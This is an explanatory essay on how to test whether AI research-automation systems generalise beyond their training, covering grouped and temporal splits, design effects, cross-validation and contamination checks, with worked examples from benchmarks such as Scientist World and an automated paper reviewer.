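# Whether AI research-automation systems generalise beyond their training methodology

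## What it means for a research system to generalise

A research system is an AI system that produces its own research designs: questions, plans, experiments or new algorithms. Most current ones are built around a large language model. Some stop at a written plan, while others go on to run the experiments and write the paper. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) splits the work into six stages, from reading the literature to producing a finished manuscript, and found that most systems were good at two or three of them. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that covers the whole sequence, though it runs experiments only on a computer.

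A research system generalises if it does good research on problems unlike the ones it learned from. *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), from the British research agency ARIA, asks whether these models can infer new rules or whether their training limits them to simple consequences of what they have already seen. A high score does not answer that question unless we have some idea of how the system achieved it.

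In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write research plans. They used ResearchPlanGen, a collection of research goals that another model had extracted from published papers. One goal concerns the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. This documentation was written for people and is often inconsistent or incomplete. The goal is to develop a framework that rewrites it automatically, learns from the models' own attempts to use the tools, and handles large numbers of tools that keep changing.

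The input is that paragraph of instructions, and the output is a plan of up to 750 words, which nobody carries out. A model judge (a language model that grades another model's work) checks the plan against a rubric, which has ten criteria for this goal. Some criteria repeat requirements stated in the goal, such as full automation. Others cover things the goal doesn't mention, such as a rule for when to stop revising. A criterion counts as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan also meets seven general guidelines, including that the solution is specific and has no overlooked flaws. The score is the share of criteria satisfied, so a plan that satisfies seven of the ten gets 0.7.

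### Where the learning happens

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, including much of published science. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, reports that academic PDFs made up 13.6% of the pretraining mix, or about 84 million documents, and that papers from a preprint server added almost another 1%. So before anyone trains a model like this to do research, it has already been trained on text about clinical trials, field surveys and a great many machine-learning experiments. Few published fields, if any, would be completely new to it.

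Post-training, the next stage, is further training of the model on a chosen kind of task. For research systems this is often reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts, a grader scores them, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Goel and colleagues did this with plans. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) did it with experiments. Its model gets a paper with one results figure blacked out, and has an hour and part of a graphics chip to redo the work behind that figure. A model can learn good research habits this way, but it can also learn whatever else the grader happens to score highly.

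The last place is search during a single run. The system tries many candidate solutions to one problem, scores them and builds on the best. Usually the model stays frozen and only the record of past attempts grows. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) instead kept training the model during the run, for 50 rounds of 512 attempts on the same problem. Its stated aim is to solve that problem, not to generalise to others. Improvement during a run, however steep, is therefore no evidence about how the system will do on the next problem.

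### Three explanations of a good score

If a system scores well on a research goal that was not in its post-training, it may be recalling an answer it has seen before or looking one up. This is usually called contamination, meaning that the test problems, their answers or close copies are in the model's training data or in sources it can access. A model wrote the items in the rubric above with access to the original paper, so a system that had read the paper would have an advantage on the items that the goal leaves unstated.

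Another explanation is that the system reuses surface patterns. Machine-learning papers typically report results on the usual benchmarks, include the usual ablations (experiments that remove one component to see what it contributed), and have a recognisable tone. A plan with all of these looks competent whether or not it would work. Goel and colleagues found a crude form of this when they trained a small model to imitate reference solutions. The model learned the style, down to the same first word, but began to miss requirements stated outright in the goal. The share of rubric items it satisfied fell from 12.0% to 3.4%, although the reference solutions scored 24.1%.

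*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) can be read as evidence that human experts sometimes favour research ideas for qualities that don't reliably make them work. In the study, 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea from either an expert or a language model, and reviewers scored the ideas before and after execution. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on every measure. On expected effectiveness, the model's ideas led by 6.00 to 4.83 before execution, but trailed by 4.13 to 4.78 on effectiveness afterwards, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). That final deficit is not statistically significant if each idea counts as one data point, so the evidence for the larger drop is solid, but the evidence for a reversal is not.

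The remaining explanation is that the system has a method, a way of working that still succeeds where familiar patterns do not apply. King (2026) makes a useful distinction in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. Running the same optimiser on new parameters is weak evidence of transfer, but recognising that a new problem needs a different representation, causal model or experimental strategy is much stronger evidence.

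Being able to use a method also takes more than knowing its name. On the research tasks of *ASI-Bench* (2026), withholding the method's name lowered the average score only from 29.10 to 26.62, while withholding the step-by-step guidance lowered it far more. Similarly, in the case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the agents could do the engineering but responded uncreatively when the research design turned out to have shortcomings.

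### An invented example

A research system might be post-trained only on controlled machine-learning experiments, in which it changes one component, holds everything else fixed, repeats the run with several random seeds and compares the results. A user might then ask it to plan a study that uses ten years of hospital records to test whether a common blood-pressure drug lowers the risk of dementia.

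Here the system cannot assign the drug to anyone. Doctors decided who got it, for reasons that may be related to dementia. The records also include only people who came into the healthcare system. King describes this kind of selection as a standard trap, because a system with no model of what it could have observed but did not may mistake a bias in the measurements for a fact about nature.

If the system scores well because it recalls published studies, its plan will closely resemble one of the same drug. The plan may be excellent, but it will require whatever data that study used, such as a brain scan at the start, even if these hospitals never recorded one. Its plans will be much worse for drugs that nobody has studied.

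If the system has learned only surface patterns, its plan for studying whether a drug prevents dementia will look like a machine-learning paper. It will compare several baselines, drop variables one at a time as an ablation, report how accurately the model predicts dementia in unseen patients, and repeat everything with five random seeds. None of these steps establishes whether the drug prevents dementia. A model can predict dementia very well and still be wrong about the drug's effect, and an ordinary regression gives the same answer under all five seeds.

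A system with a method would start from the purpose of a controlled experiment, which is to rule out other reasons for a difference between two groups. Since it cannot assign the drug, it would look for another way to rule them out. It might compare people starting this drug with people starting a different blood-pressure drug, and follow both groups from their first prescription. It might check an outcome the drug should not affect, such as appendicitis, because a difference there would suggest the two groups were never comparable. It would also examine how people come to be included in the records.

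A lenient grader with a checklist could give these plans similar marks. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to change the problem so that the explanations predict different results. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tested for recall by keeping the wording of simulated laboratory tasks and changing the hidden facts. In 8 of the 10 altered cases that allowed a verdict, the agent's conclusion followed the new facts, which would not have happened if it had relied on memory of the original study.

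Even if the system produces a sound plan for the dementia study, it may have learned the method from pretraining, which includes plenty of epidemiology, rather than from its machine-learning exercises.

### Two senses of "training methodology"

"Training methodology" can mean two things, so asking whether a system generalises beyond it raises two questions. The phrase can mean the research methods in the training material, which for the invented system are controlled experiments. It can also mean how the system was trained, including the format of the tasks, the reward and the grader. Goel and colleagues' models were trained to turn a one-paragraph goal into a plan of under 750 words, which a language model graded using a rubric.

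A system can generalise beyond the research methods it practised without generalising beyond the way it was trained. Suppose the invented system writes a good observational plan but fails when the hospital wants a forty-page protocol, or when a statistician grades the work. It has generalised to a new research method, but not to a new format or grader. A system could also fail in the opposite way, satisfying any grader in any format but only when the study is a controlled experiment.

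### What a test holds out

A test supports a claim of generalisation only for the ways in which the test material differs from the training material. Scores on familiar and unfamiliar material can move in opposite directions. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), a study of language-model agents on tasks such as household chores, reports preliminary experiments in which scores rose within the training domain but fell in unseen environments as reinforcement learning went on, a decline that in-domain tests alone would have missed.

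For research systems, six dimensions matter most.

| Dimension | Example of a test that holds it out | What often stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Goals from papers that were not in training | Field, period, format, grader |
| Date | Problems from after the training cutoff | Field and usual methods |
| Field | Medical goals after training on machine learning | Format and grader |
| Kind of method | Observational studies after controlled experiments | Format and grader |
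| Dataset or model size | A new algorithm on unseen data or a larger network | The type of task |
| Grader | Human experts or a real experiment in place of the training grader | The goals |

Falck and colleagues trained on 242 tasks from machine-learning papers and tested on 68 from papers that apply AI to the sciences. This split holds out the papers and, to a fair extent, the field, but not the date, since the two sets of papers overlap in time. Training and testing also share the same task format and the same model judge for the main scores. The kind of method probably differs little as well, because every task has to fit on part of one graphics chip.

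Dimensions also tend to change together. A switch from machine learning to medicine brings in more observational studies, so a drop in score could come from the change of field, the change in methods, or both. There are more dimensions to consider for systems that work in physical laboratories. King warns that a system may "overfit an entire scientific workflow", and wants tests on new instruments, organisms, types of measurement and laboratories.

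### A general system and a general product

So far the thing that generalises has been the system. Its products can generalise too, or fail to, and that is a separate matter. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, set out the levels clearly. Suppose a system designs a loss function, the formula that tells an image classifier how wrong it is during training, and develops it on two image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. There are then three things to check:

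- The classifier generalises if it labels new images from those same collections correctly.
- The loss function generalises if it also trains a good classifier on a collection the system never worked with, such as CIFAR-100.
- The system generalises if it does well on a different assignment altogether, such as designing an optimiser for language models.

Goldie and colleagues use "meta-train" for the datasets on which the system develops an algorithm and "meta-test" for the unseen datasets on which the algorithm is then tested. They found that most existing benchmarks have no meta-test datasets and score the algorithm on the ones it was developed on. This matters because, in their own experiments, the ranking of the invented algorithms changed from one dataset to another even within a single task. In *Auto Research for Materials*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly object that evaluators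 usually judge automated research by the final pipeline alone.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for an agent that rewrites its own code. It calls generalisation first-order when the agent's solutions still perform well on hidden data from the same task, and second-order when the rewritten agent does better on benchmarks that were not used to select it.

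How widely a research system applies can differ from how widely its products apply. Yuksekgonul and colleagues applied one procedure to mathematics, graphics-chip code, programming contests and biology, and set records in almost every problem they tried. On one type of chip, they cut the running time of a particular routine to 2,198 microseconds, against 4,531 for the best human entry. The procedure works across many fields, but each product solves one problem, which is all a faster routine needs to do. Falck and colleagues argue that this is typical, and that what agents find by optimising for a benchmark score tends not to carry over to other uses. Conversely, a system that can only design optimisers might still find one that works for nearly every network. A laboratory that only wants the faster routine can test the routine, but one that wants a system for next year's problems needs evidence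 about the system itself, which a list of its best products does not provide.

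## Held-out tasks and cross-validation

The most common test of a research system is a random held-out split. An evaluator might collect 1,000 research tasks, train the system on 800 chosen at random and score it on the other 200. The average score estimates how well the system would do on further tasks from the same source.

A good score on held-out tasks is evidence only about tasks from the same source. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, imaginary pool. The test score estimates performance on that pool, with a margin of error that shrinks as the number of questions grows, but it doesn't measure performance on questions outside the pool. If all 1,000 tasks ask for a short plan for a machine-learning experiment, a good score on the 200 held-out tasks is evidence about how well the system writes other plans of that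 kind.

Evaluators can also report the generalisation gap:

generalisation gap = average score on training tasks − average score on unseen tasks

A system that satisfies 62% of rubric items on its training tasks and 55% on unseen ones has a gap of 7 percentage points. A large gap suggests that the system memorised details specific to its training tasks, but a small gap is harder to interpret because a system that performs poorly on both sets, scoring 20% on each for example, has no gap.

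The two sets of tasks also have to be equally hard. A random split makes them so on average, but other splits may not. In the replication tasks of Falck and colleagues, the science papers used for testing were generally harder than the machine-learning papers used for training. This held for every agent, including commercial models that had not trained on either set. A drop in the raw score of their agent, Faraday, from the training papers to the test papers would therefore partly reflect the difficulty of the test papers.

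### When one paper yields several tasks

Random splitting goes wrong when tasks are related. Falck and colleagues made 310 tasks from 100 papers, with 1 to 13 tasks per paper. Two of their training tasks come from a 2006 paper on manifold regularisation, a way of using unlabelled data to improve a classifier. One is about handwritten digits and the other about web pages, but both need the same family of algorithms. If they had split the tasks at random, one could easily have ended up in the training set and the other in the test set, and the agent would have been tested on algorithms it had already practised implementing.

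A random split would often put tasks from the same paper in both training and test sets. If 20% of tasks go into the test set at random, a test task from a two-task paper has an 80% chance of having the other task in training. For a test task from a ten-task paper, at least one of the other nine is almost certain to be in training.

A grouped split fixes this problem. The evaluator assigns each paper, with all its tasks, to either the training set or the held-out set. Splitting by field, as Falck and colleagues did, also keeps each paper's tasks together.

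*IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) faced a less obvious version of the problem. The system has three separately trained agents: one finds the limitation that existing work shares, one looks for a mechanism in another field that might overcome it, and one writes the proposal. Each of the 14,977 machine-learning papers in the dataset supplies training material for all three. Liu, Tao and colleagues randomly assigned 14,500 papers to training, 200 to validation and 277 to the test, and used the same split for every agent. If each agent had had its own random split, the proposal writer might have trained on a paper whose problem the whole system later faced in the test.

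The general rule is to split at the highest level of grouping in the data. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) uses the example of programs that classify therapists' remarks. If the same therapist's remarks are on both sides of the split, the program can benefit from learning that therapist's quirks, and it will do worse on a new therapist. Anglin allows an exception when the program will only ever process the people already in the data, since their quirks are then worth learning. Similarly, a laboratory that only wants to finish replicating the 100 papers it already has can split by task, but one that wants to know how its system will perform on new papers needs to keep all of a paper's tasks on the same side of the split.

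Grouping tasks by paper may not separate them enough, because two papers from one team may share most of their code, and dozens of papers may try small variations of one idea on the same dataset. An evaluator can instead group by team, dataset or topic, or hold out a whole kind of research method. Larger groups make the test more demanding but leave fewer groups to test on.

### Why 300 tasks can be worth 81

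A grouped split stops the leak, but it doesn't fix the margin of error. Tasks from one paper tend to go well or badly together, because they share a dataset, a method and whatever the authors forgot to explain. Ten tasks from one paper therefore tell us less than ten tasks from ten papers. The design effect, which Anglin takes from the statistics of surveys, measures how much less:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

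Here m is the number of tasks per paper and ρ is the within-paper correlation, the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between papers. If ρ is 0, tasks from the same paper are no more alike than tasks from different papers, and if ρ is 1, they all get the same score. Dividing the total number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative.

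Suppose a test has 300 tasks, 10 from each of 30 papers, and the correlation between results on tasks from the same paper is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 300 tasks are equivalent to about 81 independent ones (300 / 3.7). The true standard error is about 1.9 times (√3.7) what an evaluator would get by treating the tasks as independent.

Adding more tasks from the same papers barely helps. With 20 tasks from each of the 30 papers, the 600 tasks provide as much information as about 90 independent ones, and adding more tasks from those papers can never raise this above 100. Taking 10 tasks from each of 60 papers also gives 600 tasks, but these are equivalent to about 162 independent ones.

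A correlation near 0.3 is realistic for language-model data, though it will vary from test to test. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, the correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, and 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent answers. Miller calculated standard errors for three common language-model tests and found that grouping made them 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times as large.

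Benchmarks for research agents can be badly affected by correlation between tasks, because good papers take a lot of work to turn into tasks and a benchmark may draw on only a few. *ResearchGym* (2026) has 39 sub-tasks from only five papers. If sub-tasks from the same paper have a correlation of 0.3, the 39 are worth about 13 independent tasks. Even that is optimistic, because the usual corrections are unreliable with so few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives about 50 groups as the standard minimum. It puts the false-alarm rate at 8% to 12% when tests designed for a 5% rate are used with 11 to 20 groups.

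Correcting for tasks that come from the same paper doesn't always change the conclusion. Faraday beat both of its main rivals on 60% of its 68 test tasks, and Falck and colleagues computed their error bars over tasks, not papers. If the test papers have 3.1 tasks each, the average for the whole collection, and results on tasks from the same paper have a correlation of 0.3, the 68 tasks give about as much information as 42 independent ones. The 95% margin of error then grows from roughly 12 percentage points to 15, which puts the lower bound at about 45%. That is still above the third or so of tasks on which Faraday would come first if all three agents were equally good.

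### Cross-validation and its cost

The result of a single split also depends on which papers happened to end up on which side. In k-fold cross-validation, the evaluator divides the papers into k groups, called folds, and trains the system k times from the start, leaving out a different fold each time. The estimate is the average of the k test scores:

cross-validation estimate = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₖ) / k

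S₁ is the average score on the first fold of a system trained on all the others, and so on for the remaining folds. Five or ten folds are common. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the estimate tends to be slightly pessimistic, because each system learns from less data than is available. With five folds, it learns from 80%.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population, rather than the error of the particular model someone has fitted. For a research system, then, we can use cross-validation to judge whether a way of training tends to produce systems that generalise, and a single split to judge one system. A laboratory choosing an agent mostly cares about how that agent performs. *Bootstrapping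 the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) likewise considers the performance of the model at hand the relevant quantity in most applications. But a claim that a new kind of training works is about the procedure, and one trained system provides only a single sample of its results.

Cross-validation is nevertheless rare for trained research systems, because every fold needs a new training run. Faraday's training took 659 steps, each with ten tasks and eight attempts per task, for a total of nearly 53,000 attempts. The time limit per attempt was 30 minutes for most of the training and an hour in the later stages. Five-fold cross-validation would need over 260,000 attempts.

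Another, less obvious difficulty is that the training was not a fixed procedure that could simply be rerun. Over its five stages, Falck and colleagues changed the numerical precision, doubled the time limit, switched to a stronger coding tool, altered how the judge assigned credit and repaired the captions of 17% of the tasks. These choices mattered, since training collapsed after 50 steps when they went back to a late checkpoint and removed the new way of assigning credit. Anyone cross-validating this system would have to decide whether to repeat the same choices in every fold or make them afresh each time.

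Most evaluations have one split and one training run. The usual error bar then covers variation from the choice of test tasks, but not from which papers were available for training or from chance during training. Faraday might have turned out noticeably better or worse with a different 242 training tasks, and the size of that difference can't be estimated from a single run.

Cross-validation would help with this, but Bates and colleagues showed that its standard confidence intervals can be far too narrow, because every item is used for both training and testing and the fold scores are therefore correlated. Their remedy, nested cross-validation, requires even more training runs. For a system as expensive as Faraday, it would be more realistic to repeat the training two or three times on the same split. This would show how much the score varies by chance, though not how much it depends on the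 choice of papers. If the budget allows a few folds, they would also help to judge a particular system, since *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (2025) found that combining cross-validation results with a model's own held-out score can sharpen the estimate for that model.

### Scientist World

*Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) introduced Scientist World, a set of 1,000 recent AI papers turned into environments where an agent can run experiments and receive a score. Starting from 124,816 papers, a language model selected those that were good, cheap to reproduce and built around a method with measurable results.

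For each paper, a series of AI agents then reproduced the method, usually at a reduced scale, and wrote a problem statement that doesn't reveal it. They fixed the scoring rules, packaged everything to run on other machines, and checked the result. No human reviewed any of it. An average environment has about three experiments and 32 metrics. Half of the metrics stay hidden while the agent being tested works, to catch solutions tuned to the visible half.

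One of the papers proposed a simple replacement for normalisation layers, which keep the values inside a neural network in a stable range. The full experiment was far too large to run, so the agents shrank it to 50 image classes and a small network. The task is to train an accurate image classifier without the usual normalisation, and an agent may not use a bigger network, extra data or pretrained weights.

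The score is called Frontier-Normalized Improvement, or FNI. It measures how far an agent's method improves on the paper's own method, as reproduced in the environment:

FNI = 100 × Σ(w × δ / σ) / b

The sum runs over the paper's metrics. For each one, δ is the gain over the paper's method, w is the metric's weight, and σ is the standard deviation of the gains that a fixed group of reference models achieved. Dividing by σ puts metrics with different units on the same scale. The term b is the average absolute value of the reference models' totals on that paper, included so that every paper counts about equally.

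Suppose a paper has a single metric, accuracy, and three reference models beat the paper's method by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points. Then w = 1, σ = 1 and b = 2. A new method that gains 2 points gets an FNI of 100, and one that gains 1 point gets 50. A method that matches the paper gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative score. So an FNI of 100 means an improvement about as large as the reference models' typical improvement, which could be large or tiny in absolute terms.

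On ten of the cheaper environments, existing models beat the reproduced method in 84% of attempts when they could start from its code and in 74% when they had only the problem. Lu and colleagues also trained a model of their own, and that experiment is more relevant to generalisation.

They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, only to propose ideas. They first used supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate examples, on 1,000 pieces of reasoning and final ideas from earlier agents' attempts. They then used reinforcement learning on 1,500 ideas that agents had already carried out, scoring each idea relative to the others for the same task. Every reward came from a measured experimental result rather than a model judge.

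For each of ten held-out papers, Lu and colleagues took one idea from the small model before training, one after fine-tuning and one after reinforcement learning. A model this small cannot reliably implement its own ideas, so a much stronger one, GPT 5.6 Sol, implemented all thirty under the same conditions, with instructions to follow each idea faithfully and not substitute its own. None of the ten papers appears in any training example, so the split is grouped by paper.

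| Source of the ideas | Median FNI | Mean FNI |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.2 | 51.5 |
| After fine-tuning | 83.9 | 62.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 106.3 | 89.9 |

This design is good in several respects. Each idea went through a real experiment, the implementer was always the same, and all three versions of the model were given the same papers. The scores rose at both stages, whichever average is used.

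However, the size of the rise depends a lot on the choice of average. The median rose by 158% after training, which is the headline figure, while the mean rose by 75%. The difference is starkest for fine-tuning, which doubled the median but raised the mean by only 22%. After fine-tuning, the mean was 21 points below the median, so some papers must have scored far below the typical one. Lu and colleagues note that the spread grew with training and that the improvement varied across papers.

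### What ten papers can show

It would help to know how many of the ten papers improved, but Lu and colleagues don't report this. They plot the individual scores as dots without printing the values. The medians don't give the count either, because each is calculated separately from the ten scores and doesn't show how any one paper's score changed.

In a sign test, at least 9 of the 10 papers would have to improve for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. If training made no difference, each paper would be as likely to get worse as to improve. A result at least as lopsided as 8 improvements out of 10 would then occur about 11% of the time (p ≈ 0.11), and one at least as lopsided as 9 out of 10 about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02).

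A real but imperfect gain would often miss that standard. If the trained model had the better idea on 80% of all such papers, a test on ten of them would show nine or more improvements only about 38% of the time. With twenty papers, the chance of a significant result would rise to about 80%.

The sign test ignores the size of the improvements, which a paired t-test would use. The mean gain from start to finish was 38 points. Over ten papers, that is significant at the 5% level only if the standard deviation of the individual gains is below about 54 points. Lu and colleagues put the usual spread between the reference models on a single paper at about 100 points. The gains here could vary less because one model implemented everything, but it would be unwise to assume so.

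Each score also rests on one idea and one attempt to implement it. The small model might have produced a better idea on a second try, and GPT 5.6 Sol might have made an unlucky choice. Sampling several ideas per paper, as Miller recommends for language-model tests in general, would make each paper's score more reliable, but it would not make up for having only ten papers.

Cross-validation is more practical here than it was for Faraday, because training a small model on 2,500 stored examples takes little compute. Most of the compute would go to testing, since every additional paper needs three more runs by GPT 5.6 Sol, each of which may use up to 30 GPU-hours, as well as runs by the reference models to set the FNI scale. Still, five folds would test five separately trained models on ten papers each, fifty in total, which would be much stronger evidence that the training works.

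### One pipeline on both sides

Even a perfect score on fifty papers would be limited evidence of generalisation, because the same agents built the training and test environments in the same way. All the environments come from the less than 1% of papers that passed the same filter, and they share a problem format, a way of shrinking experiments and a scoring system. In every environment, the method to beat is an AI agent's reproduction, and the median reproduction used less than half a GPU-hour.

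These shrunken reproductions may tend to be poorly tuned in the same few ways, perhaps because they use a learning rate that suited the full-size experiment. A model trained on thousands of past attempts could then learn that a few standard adjustments usually improve the results. Its ideas would also do well on the held-out papers, even if it had learned nothing about how to approach an unfamiliar research problem. A random split cannot reveal this, because the training and held-out papers would share the same tuning problems.

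There is some evidence against this worry. Lu and colleagues report that 99% of the reproductions came within a small margin of the published results. They also required the reproductions to beat the original paper's baselines wherever the agents could rebuild those baselines. But matching published results is little evidence that a method is well tuned for an experiment a fraction of the original size.

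More test papers from the same source would also not show whether a system generalises beyond its training methodology. Liu and colleagues have 277 test papers with one problem each, so their margin of error is far smaller. But the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, converted the papers into reference proposals, served as the starting point for the trained agents and judged the test.

A better check would be to test the trained model in environments that others built differently. One option is the five papers in *ResearchGym*, whose tasks people selected and prepared by hand. Another is *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which generates its tasks automatically, but from public datasets instead of papers. If the small model's ideas also improved there, habits specific to Scientist World would no longer be a likely explanation.

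## Problems from after the training cutoff

A grouped split keeps a test paper out of post-training, but the language model underneath may still have read that paper, results included, during pretraining. A temporal split deals with this by testing the system on problems that appeared after its training data ends. It has four steps:

1. Establish the model's cutoff, the date at which its training data ends.
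2. Collect problems whose answers became public after that date.
3. Stop the system from looking up the answers while it works.
4. Compare its scores on these problems with its scores on similar ones from before the cutoff.

Testing a model on problems from papers published after its training cutoff controls for direct exposure to those papers. A model whose data ends in June cannot have memorised a paper that first appeared in September. Similar scores on problems from before and after the cutoff suggest that recall contributed little. A much lower score on the later problems could mean that the model recalled answers to the earlier ones, but there are other possible explanations. Another way to guard against recall is to alter a known problem so that its published answer becomes wrong.

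### Choosing the date

The date to compare with the training cutoff depends on what the model could recall. If a system predicts whether a conference accepted a paper, the relevant date is when the decision came out. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a test of AI reviewing, therefore used decisions from January 2026 and a model whose knowledge ends in August 2025. A preprint posted before the cutoff would do little harm to this test, because it doesn't contain the decision.

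If the system has to solve the paper's problem, though, a preprint reveals the answer, and a talk or code repository might too. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) took problems from papers at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and used models whose training cutoffs fall before its submission deadline. Some authors post a preprint months before they submit, so a model could still have seen the answer in training.

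The training cutoff is often uncertain. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) points out that a model's stated knowledge boundary does not show which documents it was trained on. The model's release date is a safer cutoff, since its training data cannot include anything published after that date. In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) trained models to predict ICLR decisions, starting from Qwen2.5 because it was the latest Qwen generation that plausibly predated the public 2025 decisions. The drawback of this approach is having to use an old model.

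Test papers need to postdate the post-training data as well as the pretraining data. Konan and colleagues went on to fine-tune their models on papers from several years, including 2025 and 2026, and then tested them on other papers from 2025 and 2026. Similarly, the training, validation and test papers for IdeaScientist, the three-agent system of Liu and colleagues, all date from 2026. In both cases the test papers postdate pretraining, so the systems probably couldn't recall them. But the systems were post-trained on papers from the same period, so the tests are weak evidence about how they would handle next year's research.

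### Keeping the answer out of reach

Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date does not reliably work, according to earlier tests that *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents* (2026) reviews. Restricting search to old documents can also let later information through. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) measured how much later information gets into models' predictions when they are supposed to reason from an earlier date. For the questions that had no answer until after every model's cutoff, nothing could leak from memory. Leakage scores on these were between 0.2 and 0.6 with only an instruction about the date, and between 16.7 and 18.5 with date-filtered search. For example, a web page may keep its original date after someone updates it, and a filter that relies on that date will let the update through.

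An evaluator can also ask the model directly whether it knows a paper. Liu and colleagues asked each of five models about ten later papers, and no model recognised any of them. Even if all 50 answers were independent, the true recognition rate could still be as high as about 6%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the check also cannot detect a model that remembers a paper's method but not its title.

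### Later problems differ in other ways

Even if the evaluator gets the dates right and blocks every leak, the later problems may be harder than the earlier ones, or just different. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of how to detect contamination, trained a classifier to tell which side of a split a test item came from, without access to the language model. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two groups, was about 86% for a split by date and 51% for a random split. Guessing would give 50%. The items before and after the date therefore had visible differences that were unrelated to any model's memory.

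One remedy is to compare problems of equal difficulty. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) has agents run experiments to rediscover published findings, and it groups its 40 tasks by difficulty as well as date. Its scores show no consistent advantage for tasks from before the cutoff. An agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini scored 64.6 on earlier easy tasks and 42.1 on later ones, which looks like recall, but it did better on the later tasks at medium difficulty (33.7, up from 28.7) and hard difficulty (20.1, up from 12.2). With GPT-5, only the medium tasks showed a clear fall, from 38.6 to 31.7. However, 40 tasks spread over six groups could easily be too few to reveal a moderate advantage.

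*InteractBench* (2026), a programming benchmark, instead moves the dividing year forward step by step and looks for a sudden drop in the score on later problems. Difficulty should change gradually, so a sudden drop near the cutoff would suggest memorisation. None of the six models showed one. However, this test could miss gradual contamination. Older problems have had more time to accumulate solutions and discussions online, so memorisation might increase steadily with a problem's age, without causing a sudden drop in the score.

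### A fall of three points

The AI Scientist, Yamada and colleagues' end-to-end system, includes an automated reviewer that predicts whether a conference would accept a paper. The reviewer uses o4-mini to write five reviews and then, acting as the conference's area chair, combine them into a decision. *The AI Scientist* (2024) tested the original reviewer only on ICLR 2022 papers, with no later group for comparison.

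Yamada and colleagues compared the newer version's decisions with the real ones on 1,000 ICLR papers from 2017–2024, which may have been in the model's training data, and on papers from 2025, after its training cutoff.

| | 2017–2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 69% ± 4 | 66% ± 3 |
| Plain accuracy | 65% | 63% |
| F1 score | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Rejected papers it would accept | 45% | 52% |
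| Accepted papers it would reject | 17% | 17% |
| Papers the conference accepted | 35% | 44% |

Human reviewers reach 66% balanced accuracy when one committee's decisions are used to predict another's. Yamada and colleagues concluded that contamination may exist but had at most a minimal effect.

That conclusion is a little stronger than the data allow. The study compared the reviewer with humans in each period, but did not test the difference between the two periods. The balanced samples contained 698 earlier papers and 876 later ones, and the fall between them was 3.1 points. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval from a rise of about 1.5 points to a fall of nearly 8. The fall could easily be chance, but a fairly large effect is also possible. The reviewer beat guessing by 19 points on the earlier papers, so a fall of 8 would remove about two-fifths of that lead. An 80% chance of detecting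 a true fall of three points would require about 3,800 papers from each period.

The error rates show that the whole fall in the headline figure comes from rejected papers, which the reviewer accepted more often in 2025. It did equally well on accepted papers in both periods. If the model had memorised decisions, we might expect the fall to be on accepted papers instead, because authors and conferences advertise acceptances but rarely rejections. A change in the papers seems at least as likely an explanation as memorisation. Perhaps rejected submissions in 2025 were better written.

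The reviewer's F1 score, which combines the share of accepted papers it finds with the share of its acceptances that are right, was higher on the 2025 sample. This doesn't mean the reviewer improved, because F1 tends to rise with the share of accepted papers, and the 2025 sample had a larger share. With the 2025 error rates and the earlier sample's acceptance share, F1 would have been about 0.59.

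Questioning a different model, GPT-5.5, also gives some reassurance. Its training data extends past the 2025 decisions, so Konan and colleagues checked what it remembered. It recognised many of the test papers, but the decisions it claimed to recall were no more accurate than chance after adjusting for its tendency to answer "accept". It also predicted decisions equally well whether or not it recognised the paper.

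Committees disagree, so even someone who knew a paper's quality perfectly could not predict every decision. Konan and colleagues roughly estimate that the highest achievable accuracy on a balanced sample is 80%. By that estimate, the automated reviewer's 66% is about halfway between guessing and the best possible score. This is decent evidence that a paper-judging component works on papers from after the training cutoff, but judging a finished paper is much easier than producing one.

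### New problems with familiar solutions

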